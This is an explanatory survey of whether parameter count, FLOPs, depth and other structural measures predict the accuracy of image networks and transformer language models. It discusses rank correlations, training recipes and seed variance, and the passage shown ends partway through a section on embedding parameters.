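# Parameter count and structural measures as predictors of neural network accuracy

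## What parameter count, FLOPs and depth measure, and how a predictor of accuracy is tested

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Researchers then measure its accuracy on examples outside that set. In image classification, accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. The parameter count is the number of trainable weights that the network stores. Bigger networks have tended to be more accurate, so people often use the parameter count to predict accuracy.

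Training a neural network can take days. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) needed 4.6 days on four graphics processors (GPUs) for their longest training run of ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2020) began with a set of about 10<sup>18</sup> possible image networks, too many to train one by one. Anyone choosing from such a set needs a proxy, a quantity that is quick to compute and predicts accuracy before full training. The simplest proxy is the parameter count. Others are structural measures, which describe how a network's parts connect. One example is the density of skip connections, the links that carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. Structural measures are of interest because two networks with the same parameter count can differ in accuracy.

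### Measures of size and cost

A network passes its input through layers in sequence. Depth is the number of these layers, and width is the number of neurons in each layer. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images before 2020, a layer's output is a stack of two-dimensional maps called channels, and width is the number of channels. Some researchers count depth in blocks, which are small groups of layers that repeat through the network. For example, 20 of Radosavovic and colleagues' blocks contain 60 layers.

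A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across a map and computes a weighted sum at every position. Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021), in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, give its costs for a k × k kernel, w channels in and out, and a map of r × r positions:

- weights: k²w²
- FLOPs (multiply-add operations for one input): k²w²r²
- activations (values in the layer's output): wr²

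A 3×3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 channels, without biases (optional constant terms), has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. On a 32×32 map, it applies each weight at 1,024 positions, which takes 37.7 million multiply-adds. On a 16×16 map, it applies each weight at 256 positions, which takes 9.4 million. The parameter count is the same in both cases because it does not depend on map size.

The formulas also show several ways to quadruple a network's FLOPs, with different effects on its other properties.

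| Design (3×3 convolutions) | Weights | Multiply-adds | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 64 channels, 32×32 map | 36,864 | 37.7 million | 65,536 |
| Four such layers in sequence | 147,456 | 151.0 million | 262,144 |
| One layer, 128 channels, 32×32 map | 147,456 | 151.0 million | 131,072 |
| One layer, 64 channels, 64×64 map | 36,864 | 151.0 million | 262,144 |

Quadrupling a convolutional network's depth or doubling its width quadruples its weights, but the deeper network produces twice as many activations as the wider one. Doubling the side length of the feature maps quadruples the FLOPs and adds no weights.

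FLOPs figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers count operations in two ways. Dollár and colleagues count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, count them separately, which typically doubles the number. This is probably why ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches, has 17.6 billion FLOPs in one publication and 33.7 billion in another.

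### What "similar cost" can mean

Researchers comparing networks may match them on parameter count, FLOPs, memory use or running time. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that most of these measures rise together within one family of networks, so the choice often matters little there, but it can change which network looks better when the families differ. Even the correlation between parameter count and FLOPs varies by type of network. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reports 0.994 for transformers and 0.772 for convolutional networks.

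Vision Transformers, which process images as patches, are an exception to the close link between parameter count and FLOPs. Changing the patch size changes the number of tokens but leaves the rest of the network alone. Dehghani and colleagues measured one such network, ViT-B, at four patch sizes. With 8×8 patches it has 86.5 million weights, needs 78.5 billion FLOPs and takes 7.17 milliseconds per image. With 64×64 patches it has slightly more weights, 95.3 million, but needs only 0.93 billion FLOPs and takes 0.11 milliseconds. Matching by parameter count would treat the two versions as similar, although the first does about 84 times as much arithmetic. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues produced the same kind of gap in a convolutional network by changing its stride, the distance the kernel moves between positions. Raising the stride from two to seven reduced operations, running time and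 energy while the number of weights stayed constant.

Matching by FLOPs has its own gaps. Wightman and colleagues measured many image networks on a single GPU. Eight of them need between 4.0 and 4.6 billion FLOPs, including these four:

| Network | Weights (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Images per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 2,537 | 1,155 |
| ViT-S | 22.0 | 4.6 | 1,762 | 682 |
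| RegNetY-4GF | 20.6 | 4.0 | 1,691 | 1,585 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.0 | 4.2 | 561 | 5,058 |

EfficientNet-B4 has the fewest weights of the four, yet it uses more than four times the memory of ResNet-50 and runs at less than a quarter of its speed. This is largely because of its activations, which a GPU has to move in and out of memory. Radosavovic and colleagues count 48.5 million activations in EfficientNet-B4 and 12.3 million in a RegNetY network with almost the same number of weights and FLOPs. Dollár and colleagues found that the number of activations tracks running time better than weights or FLOPs do.

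Networks with similar FLOPs can also use very different amounts of energy in training. Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven image networks with one protocol on the same two GPUs. ViT-B/32 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny have nearly equal FLOPs, 8.7 and 8.9 billion with multiplications and additions counted separately. Training ViT-B/32 used 0.833 kWh and took 9,935 seconds, while training ConvNeXt-Tiny used 2.579 kWh and took 38,304 seconds. Cortes and colleagues attribute the gap to a type of convolution in ConvNeXt that does little arithmetic for each memory access, so the GPU waits for data. They ran each network once, on an older GPU model, and the ratio would probably differ on newer hardware. Speed also depends on software. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), some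 layer designs ran several times slower than standard layers at almost identical FLOPs because no optimised code existed for their operations.

There may be no neutral way to match models for comparison. Dehghani and colleagues describe a language model that reads single bytes and therefore needs no large table of word pieces. Its designers used the parameters this saved to add layers, which need far more computation than the table did, so the models matched in parameter count but not in speed. Other researchers made the opposite error when they matched FLOPs by shrinking a standard model to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, against 425 million parameters and 40 layers in the model they were proposing. Matching is harder still for models that use only some of their parameters on each input, because they have both a total and an active parameter count. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting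 every available efficiency measure and plotting accuracy against each.

Some measures predict accuracy better than others. In *Prioritized Architecture Sampling with Monto-Carlo Tree Search* (2021), the rank correlation with accuracy across a set of small image networks was 0.32 for parameter count and 0.66 for FLOPs.

### Correlation statistics

Most studies of proxies report a rank correlation. Spearman's version, written ρ, compares two rankings of the same networks, here one by the proxy and one by accuracy. If no two networks tie, and d is the difference between a network's two ranks, then for n networks

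ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of networks by a proxy matches their ranking by accuracy. It is the number of pairs of networks in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. If τ is 0.44 and there are no ties, the proxy ranks 28% of the pairs in the wrong order.

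R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line explains. For a straight line with one predictor, it equals the square of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Unlike the rank statistics, it depends on the distances between values. The energy measurements by Cortes and colleagues show the difference, with energy in place of accuracy. FLOPs and energy put their seven networks in exactly the same order, so ρ is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.85 and R² is 0.728, because ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16 lie well off the line. FLOPs therefore predict which of these networks uses more energy much better than they predict how much more it uses.

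Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations also differ in size on the same data. *Searching for Network Width with Bilaterally Coupled Network* (2022) reports correlations between FLOPs and accuracy of 0.76 (Pearson), 0.79 (Spearman) and 0.59 (Kendall) for a set of networks modelled on ResNet. A Kendall correlation of 0.59 in one study and a Spearman correlation of 0.79 in another may therefore describe equally good predictors.

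### Why the range of sizes matters

Suppose six networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 by size and 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 by accuracy. Each network is one place out, so Σd² is 6 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83, which most readers would call a strong result. But in each of the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, the smaller network is more accurate. Someone with a fixed budget, choosing between two networks of about the same size, would do better by always taking the smaller. Kendall's τ is lower, at 0.6, but it doesn't reveal this pattern either.

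A narrow range of network sizes lowers the correlation between size and accuracy, even when the underlying relation is the same. Suppose accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of size, and other differences between networks scatter it around that trend with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the sizes vary enough for the trend alone to produce a standard deviation of 3 points, R² is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. With the same slope and scatter but sizes so close together that the trend produces only half a point, R² is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. A low correlation within a narrow range therefore doesn't prove that size has stopped mattering, and a high correlation across a wide range is weak evidence that size can help choose between networks of similar size.

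Measurements on real networks show the same sensitivity to range. In *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023) surveyed proxies that need no training and compared them with parameter count and FLOPs. Within the ResNet and Wide-ResNet families, both counts had Spearman correlations above 0.9 with accuracy. On benchmark collections of many small networks, the correlations fell sharply when Li and colleagues kept only the most accurate 5%. They regard this as a basic weakness of the proxies because a search aims to find the best networks. Part of the fall occurs because keeping only the top 5% narrows the range of accuracy, which would lower the correlation for almost any imperfect proxy. Selecting networks by accuracy is also different from comparing networks with the same parameter count or FLOPs.

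*CoLLM-NAS* (2025) reports a test closer to a choice made in practice. The researchers took 15 strong networks under a limit of 400 million FLOPs and ranked them with a predictor trained on the measured accuracies of 16,000 networks. Over three trials τ averaged 0.44, so even with that much training data the predictor put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Radosavovic and colleagues deliberately sampled 500 networks from a narrow range, 360 to 400 million FLOPs, and trained them all in the same way, so that differences in accuracy had to come mostly from something other than the amount of computation.

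### What else can mislead

The training recipe is the largest of the other influences on accuracy. It includes the length of training, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and the random distortions of the training images. Wightman and colleagues list accuracies for ResNet-50 from 75.3% to 80.4% on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the network itself unchanged. Under their best recipe, ResNet-152 is only 1.6 points more accurate than ResNet-50, though it has more than twice the weights. Differences between accuracies published in different years can therefore reflect the recipes more than the networks.

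Training every network with the same recipe makes a comparison fairer, but the ranking can still depend on the recipe. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer with a similar number of weights. With the ResNet recipe, ResNet-50 reached 79.9% accuracy and DeiT-S 79.6%. With the DeiT recipe, DeiT-S reached 80.4% and ResNet-50 79.2%. Ideally, each network would be trained with its own best recipe, but Wightman and colleagues consider finding these recipes unrealistic because of the resources required.

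Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, end at different accuracies. Over 100 seeds, Wightman and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.10 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with results between 79.50% and 79.98%. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so a lead of 0.2 points means little. The noise is greater on small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes pairs of runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 10,000 test examples, whose accuracies differ by more than one point. According to the paper, the more accurate run happens to suit those particular test images and is hardly a better network. Consistent with this, Wightman and colleagues found that the seed that did best on the usual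 ImageNet test set was not the best on a second test set.

Language models have the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between repeated training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. Adding test questions does not reduce this variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two network types in a simulated grid world, gives the variance of an average score as a sum of terms, and the term for differences between seeds shrinks only with more seeds. The researchers trained both types on the same 30 seeds, so every comparison was between matched runs. They also wrote down the networks, the task, the budget and the seeds before any run started.

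Such a plan guards against choosing a measure after seeing the results. If 13 independent measures unrelated to accuracy are tested on ten trained networks, the best of them will show a Spearman correlation of about 0.55 on average by chance alone. With thousands of networks this chance effect disappears, but the chosen measure may still work well only on the collection used to choose it. In *ZAPS* (2026), 13 published proxies have correlations from −0.27 to 0.78 with accuracy on one collection of 15,625 networks. Quoting only the 0.78 would give a poor idea of what to expect on other collections. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every individual proxy it compared does badly on some type of collection. It also separates methods that use accuracies to select their proxies from methods that don't, a distinction worth keeping for structural measures.

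Some proxies are also effectively parameter counts. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one popular score, Synflow, behaves essentially like a smoothed count of the weights. Such a measure can correlate well with accuracy without adding information beyond the parameter count.

A proposed predictor should therefore be tested on how well it ranks both networks of widely varying sizes and networks with similar resource requirements. Parameter count can do well on the first test and fail the second, as with the six networks above. Because parameter count is already available, a structural measure is worth computing only if it correctly ranks networks with similar resource requirements. Which of the two tests a study performs depends on whether its researchers fixed the number of weights, the FLOPs, the training recipe or none of these.

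## Convolutional image networks: size, depth and accuracy

Small convolutional networks train quickly enough for researchers to compare thousands in one study, which can show how accuracy varies among networks of the same size as well as between sizes. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on the small images of CIFAR-10 for *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019).

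### 100,000 networks and one recipe

Researchers sampled 25,000 networks from each of four search spaces, which are defined sets of networks. Every network in the study has three stages of identical blocks, and the number of blocks and channels varies from stage to stage.

| Search space | Block | Blocks per stage | Channels | Possible networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Two convolutions | 1–24 | 16–256 | 1.3 million |
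| ResNet | The same, plus a skip connection | 1–24 | 16–256 | 1.3 million |
| ResNeXt-A | Skip connection, convolutions with up to 4 groups | 1–16 | 16–256 | 11.4 million |
| ResNeXt-B | Skip connection, convolutions with up to 16 groups | 1–16 | 64–1,024 | 52.7 million |

Convolutions with groups split the channels into sets and connect each output only to the inputs in its own set, which saves weights.

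Radosavovic and colleagues trained all the networks with the same recipe, including 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Before fixing the recipe, they trained 5,000 networks from each of three search spaces with random optimiser settings, and the same settings worked best in all three. They let network size vary up to that of ResNet-56, which has 0.86 million weights and needs 0.13 billion FLOPs, and corrected for size after training.

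The networks with the lowest error (the share of test images labelled wrongly) were the largest, and the lowest error showed no sign of levelling off at the size limit. But many large networks did badly. Parameter count was therefore a good guide to the lowest error possible at a given size but a poor guide to the error of any one network. Chance differences between training runs don't explain the spread. When Radosavovic and colleagues trained a top-ranked and a middle-ranked network 100 times each, the gap between them was large compared with the variation between runs.

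### Comparing search spaces at equal size

Researchers often compare two families of networks by the best network found in each. This favours whichever family they searched more. To show this, Radosavovic and colleagues drew samples of 100 and 1,000 networks from the same ResNet space, and repeated this 5,000 times. The larger sample contained the best network in 90% of trials. Chance alone predicts about 91%, or 1,000 out of 1,100.

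They compared whole distributions of error instead. For n networks with errors e₁ to eₙ, the error distribution function is

F(e) = (1/n) Σ 1[eᵢ < e],

where the bracketed term is 1 if network i has an error below e and 0 otherwise. F(8%) is thus the share of networks with less than 8% error, and a higher curve means a larger share of good networks. The curves for the samples of 100 and 1,000 nearly coincide. The largest vertical distance between them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is 0.079, and a distance that large is unremarkable for two samples from one space (p = 0.60).

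The curves for ResNeXt-A and ResNeXt-B are clearly separated, with ResNeXt-B having a larger share of good networks at every error level, although the two spaces differ only in the widths and group numbers they allow. But ResNeXt-A contains many more small networks and ResNeXt-B has a long tail of large ones, so size alone could explain the gap.

To remove the effect of size, Radosavovic and colleagues reweighted the networks in three steps:

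1. Divide the range of sizes into k bins.
2. Give each network in bin j the weight 1/(k·mⱼ), where mⱼ is the number of networks in that bin. Every bin then has a total weight of 1/k, however many networks it holds.
3. Recompute the curve with these weights wᵢ, as F̂(e) = Σ wᵢ·1[eᵢ < e].

In an invented example with two bins, 20% of small networks and 60% of large networks have less than 8% error in both spaces below.

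| | Small networks | Large networks | Share below 8% error, unweighted | Share below 8% error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space P | 16 of 80 below 8% | 12 of 20 below 8% | 28% | 40% |
| Space Q | 4 of 20 below 8% | 48 of 80 below 8% | 52% | 40% |

Space Q looks almost twice as good only because more of its networks are large. Giving the small and large bins half the total weight each removes the difference.

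With the real networks, reweighting by parameter count or FLOPs removed most of the gap between ResNeXt-A and ResNeXt-B. Radosavovic and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may come from ResNeXt-B's wider layers and larger group numbers.

Size doesn't account for every difference between search spaces. More than 80% of the ResNet networks had less than 8% error, against about 15% of the Vanilla networks. The two spaces allow the same depths and widths and differ only in the skip connections, which add few or no weights. Radosavovic and colleagues also simulated a random search in both spaces, weighting the networks to give the same distribution of parameter counts, and the search still found good networks sooner in the ResNet space. This is direct evidence that skip connections affect accuracy in a way that parameter count doesn't measure.

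Such comparisons can depend on whether they correct for parameter count or FLOPs. Radosavovic and colleagues also sampled about 1,000 networks from each of five spaces designed for architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses the network. After correction for size, the largest gap between the curves for the best and worst of these spaces, DARTS and NASNet, was 0.51. ResNeXt-B was about level with DARTS when they corrected for parameter count, but slightly behind when they corrected for FLOPs. On ImageNet, with about 100 networks per space, it was considerably behind after correction for FLOPs.

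These networks are small by current standards. Even the ImageNet runs were limited to 6 million weights or 0.6 billion FLOPs, while ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights. However, the five architecture search spaces ranked in the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

### Depth

In 2020 Radosavovic and colleagues used the same method to look for good design rules at fixed FLOPs. They arrived at a family called RegNet, in which block width grows roughly linearly from the start of the network to the end. They then sampled 100 networks at a time, trained them for 25 epochs and estimated the depth of the best ones by drawing a quarter of the networks at random, noting the depth of the most accurate, and repeating this 10,000 times.

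The best depth stayed near 20 blocks at every FLOPs budget. Networks fixed at 20 blocks and trained for 100 epochs matched networks whose depth could vary, both on average and in the best case.

Depth is a weak predictor of accuracy for networks of this kind. As the FLOPs budget grows, accuracy rises but the best depth stays the same. Within one budget, adding blocks raises accuracy up to a point and then lowers it, and a rank correlation describes that pattern poorly. A predictor could use the distance from the best depth of 20 blocks, but that number comes from one family of networks on one dataset.

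Depth appears to predict accuracy in the ResNet series. Trained with the RegNet recipe, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 had errors of 23.2%, 21.4% and 20.9%. But the deeper networks also have more weights and FLOPs. RegNetX-4.0GF, a RegNet with 4.0 billion FLOPs and 22.1 million weights, had the same error as ResNet-101 with about half the weights and FLOPs. At about 12 billion FLOPs, RegNetX-12GF had an error of 20.3%, against 20.9% for ResNet-152. Radosavovic and colleagues limited these RegNets to between 12 and 28 blocks, while ResNet-152 has 50.

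Holding depth steady also affects running time. If only width is increased, activations grow with the square root of FLOPs, a pattern Radosavovic and colleagues found among their best networks. The EfficientNet family increases depth and image resolution as well as width, so its activations grow in proportion to FLOPs. EfficientNet-B5 needs 9.9 billion FLOPs, produces 98.9 million activations and takes 504 milliseconds to process 64 images. RegNetY-8.0GF needs 8.0 billion FLOPs, produces 18.0 million activations and takes 113 milliseconds. Among newer designs, LowFormer-B3 has the same ImageNet accuracy as FastViT-SA36 but processes nearly three times as many images per second on a GPU (*Beyond MACs*, 2026).

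### Published ImageNet networks with similar accuracy

Well-known networks give the clearest examples of similar accuracy at very different sizes. The figures below come from *Models and pre-trained weights*, in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library. They are for the original versions of the pre-trained networks and are now mainly of historical interest, since the most accurate network in the same list reaches 88.6%.

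| Network | Weights (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 | 0.71 | 56.5 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 58.2 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 15.47 | 71.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 1.50 | 69.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.09 | 76.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 0.39 | 77.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 11.51 | 78.3 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8 | 0.69 | 78.6 |

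Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first choice of label. In *SqueezeNet*, Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) set out to match AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of its weights, and the table is consistent with their result. VGG-16 has 21 times as many weights as GoogLeNet and is 1.8 percentage points more accurate. MobileNetV2 matches VGG-16's accuracy with about a fortieth of its weights.

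Much of the excess weight count in AlexNet and VGG-16 is in the final fully connected layers, where every input has its own weight to every output. In VGG-16, the first of these layers connects 25,088 inputs to 4,096 outputs and has about 103 million weights. The three fully connected layers have about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights but account for less than 1% of its FLOPs, because the network uses each of these weights only once per image. ResNet-50 averages each channel down to one number before its only fully connected layer, which needs about 2 million weights. A parameter count that includes large fully connected layers is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the network uses to extract image features.

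The table controls neither cost nor recipe, and recipes improved over the years it spans.

### How much comes from the training recipe

PyTorch has since published retrained versions of many of these networks. Retraining with a new recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9% without changing its number of weights or FLOPs. This 4.8-point gain is about twice the 2.2 points gained under the old recipes by going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, which has 35 million more weights. Retraining raised ResNet-152's accuracy by 4.0 points and MobileNetV2's by only 0.3.

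Much of EfficientNet's published lead over ResNet also comes from the training recipe. Radosavovic and colleagues retrained both families for 100 epochs without the usual extras, such as strong image distortions. Wightman and colleagues retrained them for 600 epochs with the recipe they had tuned for ResNet-50. The table shows EfficientNet's lead in percentage points, where a negative number means ResNet was more accurate.

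| Comparison | Published accuracies | Basic recipe, 100 epochs | ResNet-50 recipe, 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 against ResNet-50 | +1.0 | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 against ResNet-50 | +6.8 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 against ResNet-152 | +4.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The 4.6-point lead over ResNet-152 disappeared in both retrainings, but EfficientNet-B4 still came within half a point of ResNet-152 with about a third of its weights and FLOPs. Both recipes probably put EfficientNet at a disadvantage, because one lacks the strong regularisation (measures against memorising the training images) of its original training and the other suits ResNet-50. Radosavovic and colleagues did, however, tune the optimiser's learning rate and weight decay for EfficientNet.

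Stored accuracies can still mislead researchers who reuse them. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compared a new training method first with accuracies from a model zoo, a public collection of trained networks, and then with retrained networks. One gain of 9.0 points over a stored accuracy became a loss of 3.9 points after retraining. Across the 19 retrained cases, about a fifth of the gain over stored accuracies remained.

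### Many networks under one recipe

Wightman and colleagues used the same 600-epoch recipe to train 21 published designs with 5.3 to 145 million weights, plus four variants from their own software library. Across the 21 published designs, the Spearman correlation with accuracy works out at 0.67 for parameter count and 0.75 for FLOPs, so size predicts accuracy moderately well over this wide range. But three very different networks all reached 80.4%: EfficientNet-B2 with 9.2 million weights, ResNet-50 with 25.6 million and the Vision Transformer ViT-B with 86.6 million.

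Seven of the 21 networks need between 4.0 and 4.6 billion FLOPs. Among these, the correlation between parameter count and accuracy is −0.85. EfficientNet-B4 has the fewest parameters (19.0 million) and the highest accuracy (81.6%), while SE-ResNet-50 has the most parameters (28.1 million) and the lowest accuracy (80.0%). Seven networks are too few to establish a general negative relation, and a different training recipe could change their accuracy ranking.

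In *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, Shahriar (2026) fine-tuned nine convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, with 0.8 to 20.4 million parameters each. All were trained with the same recipe on three datasets, including CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes drawn from ImageNet). From Shahriar's figures, the Spearman correlation between parameter count and accuracy is 0.88 on CIFAR-100 but 0.57 on Tiny ImageNet. The main reason for the drop is ResNet-18, which has the second-highest parameter count but ranks eighth of nine on Tiny ImageNet. FLOPs correlate less strongly with accuracy than parameter count does, at 0.68 on CIFAR-100 and 0.42 on Tiny ImageNet.

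Shahriar trained all nine networks with the same recipe, but their earlier ImageNet training differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of each design from that of its pretraining. One pair allows a cleaner test because both networks were trained from random weights, for 20 epochs. MobileNetV4-Conv-S has about 60% more weights than the older MobileNetV3-Small and needs three times the FLOPs, but the smaller network scored 2.55 points higher on CIFAR-10, 1.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet. Shahriar trained each network only once. The recipe wasn't tuned for either, so the larger network might do better with its own.

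Pretraining has a large effect on accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 reached 86.1% on CIFAR-100 when it started from ImageNet weights. From random weights, it reached 71.2% after 20 epochs and 76.0% after 100. The remaining 10-point gap is larger than the spread among eight of Shahriar's nine networks, whose CIFAR-100 accuracies range from 80.4% to 87.0%.

### Convolutional networks and transformers at equal cost

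Comparing convolutional networks with Vision Transformers tests whether the type of layer matters when computation is equal. In an early comparison, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, ResNets needed two to four times as much training computation as transformers to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five datasets. All the networks were first trained on JFT-300M, a very large collection of labelled images.

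The convolutional networks in that test were ResNets, a design from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a modernised design, and found it competitive with Swin, a leading type of transformer. PyTorch lists both at three closely matched sizes:

| Pair | Weights (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny / Swin-T | 28.6 / 28.3 | 4.46 / 4.49 | 82.5 / 81.5 |
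| ConvNeXt-Small / Swin-S | 50.2 / 49.6 | 8.68 / 8.74 | 83.6 / 83.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Base / Swin-B | 88.6 / 87.8 | 15.36 / 15.43 | 84.1 / 83.6 |

Within each pair, the weights and FLOPs differ by at most about 1%, and the accuracies differ by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Since the training recipes may differ, gaps this small don't show that either type is better.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) instead compared convolutional networks and vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. They trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images and then further on ImageNet. They measured computation in core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 machine-learning chips and estimated the equivalent for published transformers.

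| Network | Type | Core-hours of initial training | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45 |

A change to the ImageNet stage raised NFNet-F7+'s accuracy to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. Their evidence is weaker because the transformers trained on a slightly different collection of 3 billion images, and because NFNets suit the TPU-v4 and run less well on other hardware.

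Smith and colleagues also found that the NFNets' error measure on held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as training computation rose. That computation depends on network size and the number of epochs, and the best results came from increasing the two at about the same rate. With the same amount of computation, a larger network trained too briefly did worse than a smaller one trained for longer. Parameter count alone is therefore a less complete predictor than total training computation, even within one family of networks.

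Sensible network design matters. In *Which Transformer to Favor*, Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023) trained more than 45 efficient transformers with the same pipeline, first on the larger ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet. Several of them keep the depth and width of ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer, and change only how the image patches exchange information. ViT-S reached 82.5% accuracy, Linformer 81.5%, Informer 73.5% and FNet 73.1%, a 9-point spread that depth and width don't explain.

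Nauen and colleagues included ResNet-50 as a reference, and it reached only 77.9%. The same network reaches 80.4% without the extra images when trained with the recipe that Wightman and colleagues made for it. Nauen and colleagues took their pipeline from work on Vision Transformers, which probably put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, much as the ResNet-50 recipe did to EfficientNet.

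## Transformer language models ranked by decoder parameter count

Parameter count predicts the ranking of language models of one design far better than that of the mixed image networks above, as long as the count leaves out one large table of weights. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a size correlation of 1 means that every larger model had a lower perplexity.

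### Decoder parameters and embedding parameters

A GPT-style transformer begins with an embedding table, which holds a vector of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A stack of decoder layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which handles each token separately. A final projection turns the last vector into probabilities. The decoder parameter count covers the stack of layers but not the embedding table or the projection.

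In the usual design, a layer of width W has about 4W² weights for attention and 8W² for the feed-forward step, so D layers have

N ≈ 12DW².

Models with very different shapes can therefore have the same parameter count. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, give the example of 10 layers with a width of 8,192 and 80 layers with a width of 2,900. Both have about 8 billion decoder weights.

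### 200 random architectures

In *LiteTransformerSearch*, Javaheripi, de Rosa and colleagues (2022) wanted to choose small language models for laptops, ARM processors and single GPUs without training every candidate. They randomly sampled 200 GPT-2 and 200 Transformer-XL architectures. Transformer-XL also carries over information from earlier segments of text. The models had 2 to 16 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. Each layer could have its own feed-forward width and number of attention heads, which run attention in parallel. This search space contains more than 10⁵⁴ architectures.

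Javaheripi and colleagues trained the models in full on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on the larger One Billion Word benchmark (LM1B). This took more than 25,000 GPU-hours. They fixed the training recipe for each combination of design and dataset but let size vary. The Spearman correlation between decoder parameter count and quality was 0.97 on WikiText-103 and 0.99 on LM1B. It stayed high in several further tests on WikiText-103:

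| Models tested | Number | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, all layers alike | 100 | 0.95 |
| Transformer-XL, sampled during an architecture search | 1,200 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, one learning rate for all | 100 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2, best learning rate for each model | 100 | 0.93 |
| BERT (attention to later as well as earlier tokens) | 300 | 0.96 |

Training every network with the same recipe can favour some of them, as it did among image networks. In the learning-rate test, however, the same learning rate was best for 98% of the language models.

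Decoder parameter count was a better predictor than partial training. For the 1,200 models from the search, stopping training after 500 of 40,000 steps gave a correlation of 0.92 and took 231 GPU-hours. Stopping after 5,000 steps gave 0.96 and took 2,690 GPU-hours. The decoder parameter count gave 0.98 without any training.

### Why the total count does worse

The total parameter count includes the embedding table, whose size depends mainly on the vocabulary. The Transformer-XL models used a vocabulary of 267,735 words, so a table with 512 weights per word would have 137 million weights. The decoders of the Transformer-XL models that the search selected for LM1B have about 4 to 100 million weights.

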